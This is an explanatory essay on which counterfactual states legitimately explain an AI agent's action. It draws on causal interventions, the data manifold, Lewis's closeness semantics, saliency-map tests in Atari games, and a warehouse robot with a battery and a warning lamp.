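# Which counterfactual states legitimately explain an agent's choice of action

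## What it means to explain an action by a state that did not occur

A counterfactual explanation accounts for a decision by describing a case that did not occur, in which the decision would have been different. For an AI agent's action, the explanation describes another situation and states what the agent would have done there. Almost any action has many such situations, and they can suggest quite different reasons for it. Anyone giving or judging an explanation therefore needs a rule for which situations count. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several conflicting rules.

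Here, an *agent* is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses an action. A *state* is a full description of the agent's situation at one moment, and an *observation* is the part or picture of it that the agent receives. The agent's *policy* maps what it observes to an action, or to probabilities of actions. Many agents acquire their policy through reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method in which the environment returns rewards and the policy gradually shifts towards actions that bring more of them. Researchers in this field often write "state" where the agent has only an observation. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021), for example, uses the word for a single image from an Atari video game, although one still image does not show which way anything is moving.

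### The form and its appeal

The usual wording comes from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), which is about automated decisions about people. In its example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 did not get a loan but would have got it with £45,000. More generally, a decision was made because certain variables had certain values, and it would have been different if those variables had had other values "and all other variables had remained constant".

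*Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) describes how researchers adapted this approach to agents, replacing the applicant's data with features of the state and the decision with the agent's action. The resulting explanations have the form "the agent did *a* in state *s*; in state *s′* it would have done *a′*". Here *s′* is the *counterfactual state*, and *a′* is the *contrast action*, the one someone asks why the agent didn't take. Olson and colleagues give an example from the video game Space Invaders, in which an agent moves left and shoots. With one enemy deleted from the picture, the agent moves right instead, so a viewer learns that this enemy affected the choice.

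People seem to want explanations that refer to what did not happen. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, concludes from research in the social sciences that people ask only for contrastive explanations (why this and not that), and that a complete causal account would overburden them. Such explanations also don't require the explainer to describe a system's inner workings. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from three inputs. The network had 941 weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, but a counterfactual about it has to mention at most the three inputs. There is also some evidence that counterfactuals help in practice. In a user study by Olson and colleagues, people without training in machine learning were better at spotting a flawed game-playing agent when they saw counterfactual states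 than when they saw real game images for comparison or had no explanation.

### Why the form is incomplete

Wachter and colleagues recognised from the start that many counterfactual statements are true of any one decision. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) show how a self-interested explainer can exploit this by choosing which ones to report. In their invented example, a lender's model uses income, gender and years worked. The lender truthfully tells a rejected woman that she would have succeeded with €10,000 more income and two more years of work, but doesn't tell her that she would also have succeeded had she identified as male. She would be wrong to infer that gender played no part. Wachter and colleagues warn against this inference, because a counterfactual that leaves an attribute unchanged is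 no evidence that the attribute was irrelevant.

A natural repair is to require the smallest change, but several changes may be equally small. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, describe a classifier with three yes-or-no inputs that outputs 1 if the first two inputs are both 1 or if the third is 1. It outputs 0 for the input (1, 0, 0), and flipping either the second or the third input alone changes the output to 1. In larger models, they point out, the number of equally close counterfactuals can grow exponentially or even become infinite.

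The counterfactual states that could explain an agent's action also differ in kind. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) compared four ways of producing them for a simulated agent that moves bicycles between rental stations, using states with 38 features. One method uses a neural network to generate a state that resembles those in which the agent acts differently. Its states differed from the original in about two thirds of their features, and only 82% were plausible; the others broke constraints such as the limit on how many bicycles a station can hold. The other three methods search for states by trying actions in the simulator. All of their states were plausible, and the method that changed the fewest features changed under a third of them. So a user who asks why the agent moved those bicycles gets a different answer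 depending on the software, and she cannot tell from the form of the explanation which answer to prefer.

### A robot and its warning lamp

The difficulty also arises for a much smaller agent, a warehouse robot that observes its battery percentage *b* and a warning lamp *l*, which is on exactly when *b* is below 20. At *b* = 15, with the lamp on, the robot stops work and returns to its dock. The rest of its situation (position, load, time of day) stays fixed throughout, so we can write the state as (*b*, *l*).

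Two policies would produce this behaviour. The *lamp policy* sends the robot to the dock whenever the lamp is on, regardless of the battery level, and the *battery policy* sends it there whenever *b* is below 20, regardless of the lamp. An engineer who watched either robot for a year would record the same trips, because the policies differ only when the lamp is on and *b* is at least 20, or when the lamp is off and *b* is below 20.

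| Battery level | Lamp | Lamp policy | Battery policy | Occurs in ordinary operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | on | dock | dock | yes |
| 60 | off | keep working | keep working | yes |
| 15 | off | keep working | dock | no |
| 60 | on | dock | keep working | no |

Even here there are 202 conceivable states to choose from, because the battery level can be any whole per cent from 0 to 100 and the lamp has two positions. A robot with the lamp policy would keep working in 101 of them, and a robot with the battery policy in 162.

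The question of what the robot would have done had the lamp been off can be read in two ways. If the battery is still at 15, the robot with the lamp policy keeps working and the robot with the battery policy docks. If the lamp is off for the usual reason, that the battery has enough charge, then *b* is at least 20 and both robots keep working. The clause about all other variables remaining constant seems to favour the first reading. But the connection between lamp and battery has also been constant in every state the robot has met, and switching off the lamp means changing either the battery level or that connection.

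### Interventions

To state the two readings exactly, one needs a *structural causal model*: a set of equations that give each variable's value from its causes, plus background variables whose values come from outside the model. Let the background variable *u* be the charge the robot has used since it was last full, in percentage points. The model of the robot then has three equations:

- *b* = 100 − *u*
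- *l* = on if *b* < 20, and off otherwise
- *a* = π(*b*, *l*), where *a* is the action and π is the policy

With *u* = 85, the equations give *b* = 15, then *l* = on, then *a* = dock, whichever of the two policies π is.

An *intervention* sets a variable from outside, cutting it off from its usual causes. In the model, one replaces that variable's equation with the chosen value and leaves the other equations as they are, so the variable's effects change but its causes do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill on which the gas is turned up high and the meat comes out well done. If someone could set the flame to low regardless of the gas setting, the meat would come out rare and the gas would still be on high.

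For the robot, an intervention that switches the lamp off replaces the second equation with *l* = off. The first equation still gives *b* = 15, so the policy receives the pair (15, off), the third row of the table. A technician could do this by cutting the wire to the lamp. An intervention that sets *b* to 60 leaves the lamp's equation in place, so the lamp goes out too. The other reading of the question, on which the lamp is off because the charge is sufficient, keeps all three equations and changes *u* to 80 or less. Philosophers call this backtracking, because one reasons from the supposed difference back to its causes.

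### The data manifold

The state (15, off) is well formed, but the robot never encounters it while the lamp works. Such a state is usually called *off the data manifold*. The *data manifold* is the region of possible inputs where real data lie, and a state off it combines values that rarely or never occur together in the data. Of the robot's 202 conceivable states, 101 lie on the manifold, one for each battery level. Each value in (15, off) is common by itself, so only their combination puts the state off the manifold. The related term *off-distribution* always refers to a named body of data, such as the agent's training experience, in which the state has little or no probability.

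A state can be missing from the data without being strange. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, illustrates this with a model that takes a person's income and number of pets as inputs. A negative number of pets is meaningless. Five million pets is meaningful but will not occur. Someone who earns €29,000 and has four pets may just not have appeared in the data yet. Common sense can distinguish these cases when there are two variables, but not for images or 38 features of a bicycle network, and Gajcin and Dusparic find that the field has no common understanding of what makes a counterfactual realistic. Checking whether a state is realistic is also difficult for reinforcement learning agents because they usually start without a fixed set of training data to compare it with.

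### Three rules and a dispute

The *closest-world rule* selects the state that differs least from the actual one among those in which the agent would take the contrast action. It goes back to the philosopher David Lewis's account of counterfactual statements. The *intervention rule* selects the state that results from setting the variable in question from outside and letting the other equations run. The *realism rule* allows only states that the agent could actually encounter or that resemble the data it has encountered.

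The rules lead to three different states for a robot with the battery policy. If closeness means changing as few variables as possible, by as little as possible, the closest state in which the robot keeps working is (20, on), with a healthy battery and the lamp still lit. Intervening on the lamp gives (15, off), where the robot still docks. Realism excludes both states, and the nearest state it allows in which the robot keeps working is (20, off).

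Much of the disagreement is about whether states like (15, off) may appear in an explanation at all. The argument for including them is that the robot's two possible policies differ only in these states. *Rational Shapley Values* (Watson, 2021) adds that once a model is in use, its behaviour on hypothetical cases off the manifold may interest users and regulators for its own sake. The objection is that the response to such a state may be an *artifact* of how the state was made or of computation the agent does not use in ordinary operation. If the robot's policy is a neural network that was never trained on a low battery with a dark lamp, then training did not directly determine what it does in that state.

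Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, give reason to take the objection seriously. They used synthetic data for which they knew the correct explanation to test a standard method that splices together values from different cases. The method got a quarter of its explanations wrong when the data had minimal noise and two thirds wrong when it had more. The splicing had produced abnormal inputs, and the model responded to the abnormality. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, report a similar worry about tests that delete inputs to see which ones matter. The output may change because the altered case is off the data manifold, regardless of how important the deleted input is.

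Both of these results concern feature attribution, which divides the credit for an output among the inputs and shows the dispute especially clearly. Shapley values, a common method of attribution, are calculated by revealing the inputs one by one and averaging how much each changes the expected output over all orders. The result depends on how one fills in the inputs not yet revealed. If the battery is below 20 for a tenth of the time, the battery policy has a 0.1 chance of docking before any input is revealed. Suppose the lamp is then revealed to be on. If one fills in only battery levels that occur with a lit lamp, the chance rises to 1, and the lamp gets half the credit for an action it did not influence. Filling in battery levels without regard to the lamp leaves the chance at 0.1 and gives the lamp no credit, but it requires running the policy on states such as (60, on).

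Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that whether to break or preserve the link between inputs depends on the application. They call the calculation that breaks the link "true to the model" and the one that preserves it "true to the data". For a model of loan defaults, breaking the link gave applicants better guidance on how to lower their predicted risk. In a test with gene measurements from leukaemia patients, preserving the link identified more of the genes behind a simulated drug response.

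## Fixing the question and the variables to be changed

The loan applicants and the gene researchers in Chen and colleagues' examples needed different calculations because they were asking different questions. People who ask why an agent acted as it did also want to know different things, and a state that answers one person's question can mislead another person. So the explainer should settle the question before looking for a counterfactual state. The explainer should then choose which variables to change, and whether to describe them as the agent receives them (such as pixels) or as people talk about them (such as enemies, walls or batteries).

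### Four questions about one action

Someone who asks why the warehouse robot docked may want to know whether the battery at 15 or the lit lamp made it dock on that one occasion. The useful states, such as (15, off) and (60, on), change one suspected cause and keep the rest of the occasion as it was. A robot with the lamp policy keeps working in (15, off), so for that robot the lamp made the difference. The state (60, off) doesn't help because it changes both suspected causes.

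An engineer checking the software may instead want to know what function the policy computes. All 202 conceivable states then matter, however rare they are. *Null importance* (2026), which separates several senses in which an input can be relevant, defines a measure that suits this question. The causal relevance of an input *X* to an output *Y* is the largest value, over all pairs of settings *x* and *x′*, of

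*D*( *P*(*Y* | do(*X* = *x*)), *P*(*Y* | do(*X* = *x′*)) )

Here "do" marks an intervention and *D* measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Under the battery policy, forcing the lamp on or off does not change the chance of docking, so the lamp's causal relevance is zero. Yet the engineer could predict every trip in the robot's logs from the lamp alone.

A manager planning next month's deliveries only needs to know what the robot will do in use. While the lamp works, she can consider just the 101 states of ordinary operation and ignore the difference between the two policies. If bulbs sometimes burn out, she also needs to consider (15, off), which may be the most important state, because a robot with the lamp policy would carry on until its battery was flat.

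A worker on the warehouse floor may want to know what he could change to get another result. He can bring about (20, off) by charging the battery, but he can't bring about (60, on). Gajcin and Dusparic use the term *recourse* for a sequence of actions that leads from the actual state to the counterfactual one. For example, if an agent playing the strategy game StarCraft does not attack, useful advice might be to build an army first. They add that the rules of an environment can make some features unchangeable, such as the position of a goal. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) addresses the worker's question with a model that runs the environment backwards to generate an earlier state in which the agent would have taken the action the user wanted. In a user study, these states made people better at identifying what in the environment had caused the agent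 to fail.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that confusing these questions is a common source of error in research on the inner workings of language models. They recommend stating in advance which quantity would answer the question, which interventions the claim is about, and which hypotheses the evidence cannot distinguish. They give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them or picking them up reveals no difference, but a magnet does. Similarly, watching the robot for a year does not reveal whether it follows the lamp policy or the battery policy.

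### The contrast in the question

Even a question about one occasion is incomplete until the questioner says what she expected instead. *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem* (Lavelle, Botterill and Lock, 2012) points out that "Why did Bob fly to Paris?" can mean why he didn't take the train, why he didn't fly somewhere else, or why nobody else went. Philosophers call the thing that happened the *fact* and the alternative the *foil*. For an agent, the foil is usually the contrast action.

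The best-known account of such questions is Peter Lipton's. His Difference Condition says that to explain why P happened rather than Q, we must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of the case where Q did not happen. In Lipton's *Making a Difference*, a drought explains why India had a famine this year rather than in other years. It does not explain why India had a famine when other countries with a drought did not, but India's failure to store food might.

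The choice of foil therefore determines what the comparison holds fixed. Suppose someone asks why the robot docked now and not an hour ago, when its battery was at 40% and its lamp was off. Both the battery and the lamp have changed since then, so both satisfy the condition. But if someone asks why this robot docked when a second robot of the same type, also at 15% but with a broken lamp, kept working, only the lamp is left as an answer. A foil also narrows what "not docking" means, since the robot could have kept working, stopped in the aisle or gone to another dock.

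This narrowing helps someone who wants to repair something. Lipton imagines a car that gives off thick black smoke. A complete list of the smoke's causes would not help the owner much, because many of them also cause the car to run normally, and removing one might stop the engine. She needs to know why the car is smoking rather than running normally.

Lipton admits that his condition works smoothly only when there are two actual cases to compare. He also leaves open what counts as a counterpart, and what to do when several differences work together or against each other. These gaps matter for agents because there is often no second robot to compare with the first. The explainer has to use a counterfactual state instead, and decide what it shares with the actual state. In a real second case, those shared features would already be settled.

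Lavelle and colleagues raise a further difficulty with explaining events by things that did not happen. Milk goes sour because Clover didn't put it back in the fridge. The Queen didn't put it back either, and the milk would have stayed fresh if she had, but nobody accepts her omission as an explanation. Similarly, the robot would have kept working if someone had swapped its battery, fitted a larger one or retrained its policy. They answer that the context of a why-question already restricts which absences can explain the outcome. An automated explainer does not share that context, so someone has to list the variables that may change.

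### What may vary besides the state

Most methods for agents change only features of the current state. Gajcin and Dusparic argue that this is too narrow, because agents pursue goals over many steps. They propose five kinds of variable, based on a model of what causes agents' behaviour from Dazeley and colleagues' *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (2021).

| What varies | Example |
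|---|---|
| State features | The agent would have acted differently if a feature of its present situation had had another value. |
| Goal | A taxi takes a long route to collect a second passenger. With the goal of delivering the first, it would have taken the short one. |
| Objective | A car fails to slow down and crashes. If it had preferred safety to speed, it would have slowed down. |
| Event | A car takes a detour. If the shorter road had not been blocked, it would have used that. |
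| Expectation | The agent would have acted differently under other laws or social conventions. |

The outcome being explained can also vary. A passenger is unlikely to ask why a car changed its steering angle slightly, but might ask why it took one route instead of another. Gajcin and Dusparic therefore allow the outcome to be a single action, a plan or a whole policy, which gives fifteen types of explanation.

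Some of the five kinds are easier to use than others. If a taxi's policy receives the current destination as an input, the goal is in effect another state feature, and one can change it and run the policy again. A preference for speed over safety often has no such input. It comes from the rewards used in training and is spread across the network's weights. "If it had preferred safety" then means "if we had trained a different agent", and what that agent would have done depends on how one imagines the training.

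### Changing pixels or changing the game

Researchers have tried to explain many agents that play video games from images. Early work usually used *saliency maps*, heat maps laid over the image to mark the regions that most affect the network's output. Such a map can be made by blurring or masking one region at a time and recording how much the output changes, so it summarises the effects of many small counterfactual changes to the image. Researchers often took the bright regions to be what the agent was attending to.

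*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) uses a causal graph to analyse the practice of blurring patches of the image. The game state, which includes the position of every object, determines the pixels through the game's drawing function. The pixels determine the network's output, which determines the action. Blurring a patch intervenes on the pixels but not the game state. The drawing function would not produce the resulting image, so the network's response to it may be an artifact.

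They distinguish three kinds of change to an image:

- A *distortion* changes pixels but neither the game state nor any concept a person would use to describe the scene. Adversarial noise, which alters a network's output without visibly altering the image, is an example.
- A *semantics-preserving* change alters the game state, and with it the picture, but keeps the concept under study. Mirroring a symmetrical game does this for the concept of a gap in a wall, though not for the concept of a gap on the left.
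- A *fat-hand* change is a clumsy one, in which the experimenter means to alter one thing and alters other relevant things too. Teleporting the player to a new position, for instance, also changes its distance from every enemy.

Atrey and colleagues then surveyed how researchers had used saliency maps. They searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 of them. All 46 treated bright regions as the agent's focus, and 40 also proposed what the agent had learned. Only 3 came with further experimental evidence. In one of these cases, researchers suspected that an agent playing Ms Pac-Man had memorised its route. They added a pellet next to the route, and the agent didn't collect it. Some of the other claims were hard to test, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

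To test claims of this kind, Atrey and colleagues used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets an experimenter edit the game state. They began with Breakout, in which the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Trained agents often open a tunnel through the wall, and the tunnel lights up on saliency maps, so a popular view was that agents learn to aim at tunnels. If the maps were evidence for this, the bright region should move with the tunnel. The researchers mirrored the bricks alone, and then the bricks, ball and paddle together. They also shifted the bricks sideways, first with the ball and paddle in their original positions and then with both at the far left. The tunnel became less salient as the bricks moved left and more salient as they moved right, and the mirrored scenes did not produce mirrored maps. The tunnel's salience therefore depended heavily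 on its position on the screen. This undermines the maps as evidence that agents aim at tunnels, but it does less to settle whether they ever do, because the experiment measured salience and not where the agent sent the ball.

The other two cases come from Amidar, a game in which the player covers a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player, which suggested that the agent used it to guide its route. The researchers froze the display, counted it down from 3,000, reset it to zero at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. All four changes reduced the agent's reward over the first 1,000 steps, usually because it died early, so the display did affect its play. But the score's salience changed over time in almost the same way as in the unaltered game. For object-based maps, the correlation between the change in salience and the change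 in reward was only between 0.04 and 0.27, so the maps would not have shown which changes reduced reward the most.

Enemies near the player also seemed more salient than distant ones, which suggested that the agent had learned to watch for nearby enemies. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between distance and salience was never stronger than 0.3 for any enemy. When the researchers moved the enemies closer or farther away, the correlation fell below 0.07. They concluded that saliency maps can suggest hypotheses about an agent but can't establish them.

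### The objection that the network receives only pixels

A defender of pixel changes can reply that the network receives only pixels, not the game state, so only pixels can cause its output. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) make the general argument in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They distinguish the real features of an object from the values fed into an algorithm, and observe that it is the values that cause the output. They say that to find out what one input contributes, one should set it directly, even if this breaks its usual connection with the other inputs.

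This is a good argument if the question is what function the network computes. It doesn't help with claims about tunnels or enemies, because changing pixels need not change any such concept. If covering an enemy with a grey square changes the agent's action, the agent may be responding to the enemy's absence or to the square itself.

Changes to the game state are also consistent with the defender's premise, since they too reach the network only through the pixels. But they change the pixels together, as would happen if the enemy really were somewhere else. Atrey and colleagues note that someone without an editable game could have produced their Breakout images by manipulating pixels. So whether the finished image depicts a state of the game matters more than whether the explainer edits the game or the pixels.

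Editing the game has problems of its own. Toybox can draw a score that counts down, which an Amidar player would not normally see, so part of the lost reward may be an artifact. The experimenter also chooses the concepts, and Atrey and colleagues warn that the network may divide up the scene quite differently. If the result for "distance to the enemy" is negative, the network may still be using some related quantity that has no name. Atrey and colleagues add that repeated changes within a game would not work well for agents with a memory.

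### Later tests

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, took the approach further with HackAtari, a tool that edits the memory of the original Atari games. It offers more than 224 variations of over 33 games. One variation tests an earlier finding that agents trained on Pong, a simple version of table tennis, had learned to estimate the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, which moves up and down with the ball. Importance maps for these agents highlight the ball and both paddles, which makes it look as if the agents follow the ball itself. The variation freezes the opponent while the ball approaches the agent, so the paddle's position no longer tracks the ball's height, but the ball remains visible.

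A lower score in an altered game could just mean that the game is harder. To check this, Blüml and colleagues had people play 15 games and a variation of each. People did better on 13 of the variations. IMPALA, the most robust of the agents that play from pixels, lost more than half of its performance on 10. Agents that receive a description of the objects instead of pixels coped with changes of colour but still did badly on most changes to the gameplay, so pixel input can't be the only cause. Such a drop shows that an agent relied on something the variation removed, but identifying what that was requires a narrow change, like the frozen paddle.

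Other researchers have built similar checks into their explanations. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) tests its importance maps for Super Mario Bros by removing objects. Removing a brick that the map marks as important stops the agent from jumping to the right, but removing the ground behind Mario makes no difference. *STACHE* (2025) runs an exact search over named variables instead of pixels, which requires an environment with discrete states. Both are exceptions, since according to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers still typically make saliency maps for one agent in a few states and interpret them by eye.

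Recent work on robots shows how much the result depends on which variable is changed. Vision-language-action models control a robot using camera images and a written instruction. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) changed the instruction. The models still performed well on a set of simulated tasks when given no instruction, and when they received a new instruction in a familiar scene, they often reached for the object from the training task. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) examines what happens when the object moves. In one model, π0.5, the attention linked to the object's name follows the object, but a shortcut from the instruction to the action can override what the model has located. Changing only the instruction would suggest that these robots rely too much on what they see, while moving only the object would suggest that they rely on it too little.

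### Choosing in practice

The wording of the claim is a good guide to the level of description. Testing "The agent moved left because of the enemy" requires states in which the enemy is elsewhere or absent and the picture is still one the game could draw, whereas testing "The network responds to these pixels" requires changing the pixels. For an agent built on a language model, the corresponding choice is between changing the words of a prompt and changing the situation they describe. It also helps to write down which response would count against the claim before running any tests.

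Some signs of a wrong choice are visible in the counterfactual state itself. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reproduces a counterfactual state, generated by Olson and colleagues' method, that is meant to show when an agent would move Ms Pac-Man left, but Ms Pac-Man is missing from the image. The agent's output for that image may still be a fact about the network, but it can't explain a move in the game.

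Other signs appear only when one varies the test. If the explanation is about a tunnel, the evidence for it should remain when the tunnel is moved, but in Breakout it disappeared. If several things changed at once, the explainer should change them separately before naming one as the reason. And if the user asked what she could do differently, a state she cannot bring about does not answer her question.

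## Measuring how close a counterfactual state is

Once an explainer has fixed the question and the variables that may change, the most common way to choose among the remaining states is to take the closest one. Philosophers use "closeness" to mean similarity between whole possible worlds, including their histories and laws of nature. Computer scientists borrowed the phrase "closest possible world" from philosophers, but usually mean *feature distance*, a number computed from the values of the variables in two states. The two measures can select different states.

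### Lewis's nested spheres

David Lewis begins *Counterfactuals* (1973) with the sentence "If kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over". He takes it to mean that kangaroos topple over in every possible world where they have no tails and which otherwise resembles ours as much as that allows. Worlds where tailless kangaroos use crutches don't count, because they differ from ours more than the missing tails require.

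Lewis pictures the actual world at the centre of a set of nested spheres. Each sphere contains all the worlds that resemble the actual one to at least a certain degree, so larger spheres include less similar worlds. To evaluate "if A were the case, C would be the case", one finds the smallest sphere that contains a world where A is true (an A-world). The counterfactual is true if C holds in every A-world in that sphere. If no sphere contains an A-world, the counterfactual is trivially true.

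There may be no smallest sphere that contains a world where the antecedent is true. For example, if a battery's charge can exceed 20% by ever smaller amounts, no world where it exceeds 20% is the closest. Lewis's definition in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979) also covers such cases. On this definition, leaving aside the trivial case where A is impossible, "if A were true, C would be true" is true if and only if some world where A and C are both true is more similar to the actual world than any world where A is true and C is false.

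Robert Stalnaker's earlier theory, in *A Theory of Conditionals* (1968), is simpler. A "selection function" picks out a single closest world for each supposition, as *On Stalnaker's Indicative Conditionals* explains. The two theories differ when worlds tie. Suppose the warehouse robot's battery is at 19, and someone asks what it would have done if the level had been one point different. At 18 it docks, and at 20 it keeps working. For Lewis the two worlds tie, so it is not true that the robot would have docked or that it would have kept working, although it might have done either. For Stalnaker one of the two worlds is the closest, but nothing determines which one.

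In *Ordering Semantics and Premise Semantics for Counterfactuals*, Lewis (1981) plays down his disagreement with Stalnaker, on the grounds that a counterfactual is true on his theory exactly when it is true on Stalnaker's no matter how ties in closeness are broken. This is a useful check on explanation software that returns a single state. If another state is equally close, the software has broken a tie, and the user should know that the other state would have served equally well.

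### What counts towards similarity

Lewis calls his truth condition "only a skeleton" because it does not specify which resemblances matter. The philosopher Kit Fine showed that this choice can determine whether a counterfactual is true. It seems true that if Richard Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust. But a world where he pressed it and a small fault stopped the signal looks far more like ours than a world in ruins does. If the world with the fault is the closest, Lewis's theory implies that there would have been no holocaust.

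Lewis replies that the similarity governing counterfactuals need not match our offhand judgements of similarity. He assumes that the laws of nature are deterministic and compares four kinds of world in which Nixon presses the button. A "miracle" is an event that breaks the actual world's laws. The table adds the equivalent worlds for a robot with the lamp policy.

| World | Nixon presses the button | The robot's lamp is off |
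|---|---|---|
| *w*₁ | A few extra neurons fire in his brain, he presses the button, and the holocaust follows. | A small miracle puts out the lamp just before the robot chooses, and events then follow the laws. |
| *w*₂ | Nothing breaks a law, but the whole past is different. | Nothing breaks a law, but the whole past is different, and the battery has more charge. |
| *w*₃ | He presses the button, and a second small miracle stops the signal. | The lamp goes out, and a second small miracle makes the robot dock anyway. |
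| *w*₄ | He presses the button, and a huge miracle stops the signal and removes every trace of his act. | The lamp goes out, and a huge miracle then restores everything to how it actually was. |

People who accept Fine's counterfactual are thinking of *w*₁, so Lewis looks for standards that make *w*₁ the closest. He arrives at this order of priority:

1. Avoid big, widespread and varied violations of law.
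2. Maximise the region of space and time in which the facts match exactly.
3. Avoid even small, local violations of law.
4. Approximate similarity of fact has little or no importance, even in matters that concern us greatly.

The huge miracle rules out *w*₄, and the different past rules out *w*₂. In *w*₃ the second miracle produces only an approximate match, because Nixon's fingerprints are still on the button and a tape has recorded the click.

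For the robot, this ranking selects a world where the battery is still at 15 and the lamp is off, so the policy receives (15, off). A similarly small miracle could have charged the battery an hour earlier, and the lamp would then be off for the usual reason, but that world ranks lower because it loses an hour of exact match. In the selected world, a robot with the lamp policy keeps working, perhaps until its battery runs out and it blocks an aisle. If closeness were judged by overall resemblance instead, the closest world would be one where the robot docked anyway, and the explainer would wrongly conclude that the lamp made no difference.

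The ranking has weaknesses as a guide to disputed cases. Lewis chose it because it gives the right results for counterfactuals that people already accept, which he says is the proper order of inquiry, so it gives little independent support to disputed ones. He also leaves open whether approximate similarity should count a little or not at all, since examples support both answers. Adam Elga later argued, in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, that the analysis fails for many ordinary irreversible processes because it does not give the result that later events depend on earlier ones but not the reverse. That would weaken Lewis's reason for leaving the battery at 15. An explainer can still stipulate that the past stays as it was, and Lewis grants that an analysis that includes this stipulation works well in ordinary cases.

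### From worlds to features

Wachter and colleagues turned the closest possible world into something a computer can search for. In their definition, an ideal counterfactual changes the input values as little as possible while producing the other output. They find it by solving

arg min over *x′*, max over *λ*, of  *λ*(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

Here *x* is the actual input, *x′* a candidate for the counterfactual input, *f* the trained model and *y′* the desired output. The squared term penalizes missing that output, and *d* penalizes moving away from the actual input. *λ* sets the balance between the two penalties, and one raises it until the output is close enough to *y′*. The search can use much of the same software as training, but it adjusts the input instead of the network's weights. For an agent with a few distinct actions, the task amounts to finding the state *s′* with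 the smallest *d*(*s*, *s′*) in which the policy gives the contrast action.

The result depends on *d*, for which Wachter and colleagues recommend

*d*(*x*, *x′*) = Σₖ |*x*ₖ − *x′*ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of variable *k*, the median distance of its values in the data from their median. Dividing a change in the variable by MADₖ measures the change relative to how much the variable typically varies.

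Using absolute differences instead of squared ones keeps the explanation short. If the model's output is a weighted sum of its inputs, the nearest state by absolute differences that gives the desired output changes only the variable with the most effect per unit of distance. Squared differences count one big change as farther than several small ones, so the search spreads the change over many variables. Wachter and colleagues saw this in their model of law students' grades, whose inputs were an earlier grade average, an admission test score and race. With absolute differences, the grade average stayed the same for all five students in their example, and three of them needed only a different test score.

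A search that treats a category as a quantity can return values that match no category. In the same example, the data coded race as 0 or 1, but the search returned values such as 0.1 and 0.2. Wachter and colleagues therefore also ran a version that allowed only 0 and 1.

### The robot's nearest states

To measure distances for the robot, we can write the lamp as 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off, and divide changes in the battery level by 100. The distance from the actual state (15, on) is then

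*d* = |change in *b*|/100 + |change in *l*|

For a robot with the lamp policy, the nearest state in which it keeps working is (15, off), at distance 1. For a robot with the battery policy, the nearest such state is (20, on), at distance 0.05. Neither state occurs in ordinary operation, where the nearest state in which both robots keep working is (20, off), at distance 1.05.

The distance rule is useful here because each of the two nearest states, unlike (20, off), changes only the variable that the policy uses. The units don't matter for these two policies, since any positive weights give the same nearest states.

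The units do matter for other policies. Suppose a robot follows a *double-check policy*, docking only when the lamp is on and *b* is below 20. This policy also fits the robot's logs. Under it, the robot would keep working in both (15, off) and (20, on), and which of these states is nearer depends on how large a battery change counts as one unit.

| One unit of battery change | Distance to (20, on) | Distance to (15, off) | Variable named in the explanation |
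|---|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 0.05 | 1 | battery |
| 5 points | 1 | 1 | either (a tie) |
| 1 point | 5 | 1 | lamp |

A scale that has nothing to do with the policy determines whether the user is told that the robot docked because of its battery or its lamp.

Taking the scale from the data does not always help. If the lamp is on a tenth of the time, its median and median absolute deviation are both 0, so the formula divides by zero. The same happens with any yes-or-no variable that takes one value more than half the time. Someone then has to choose a unit for the lamp by hand. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, warn that explanations of this kind are "far more complex and subjective than they appear".

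### Whether feature distance can stand in for similarity

Some researchers treat a small feature distance as closeness in Lewis's sense. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, for example, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) model "Lewisian counterfactuals" as changes that stay below a distance threshold. But feature distance measures approximate similarity between two situations at one moment, which Lewis ranks last and thinks may not count at all. It ignores the situations' histories and the laws that connect their variables.

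This omission matters if we suppose that the robot's battery had been at 20. On Lewis's account, a small miracle adds the charge and events then follow the laws, so the lamp goes out and the state is (20, off). Keeping the lamp on would take another miracle. The nearest state by feature distance, however, is (20, on). If we suppose instead that the lamp had been off, both approaches give (15, off). Lewis's account keeps the battery at 15 to preserve the past, while the distance rule keeps it there because changing it would increase the distance.

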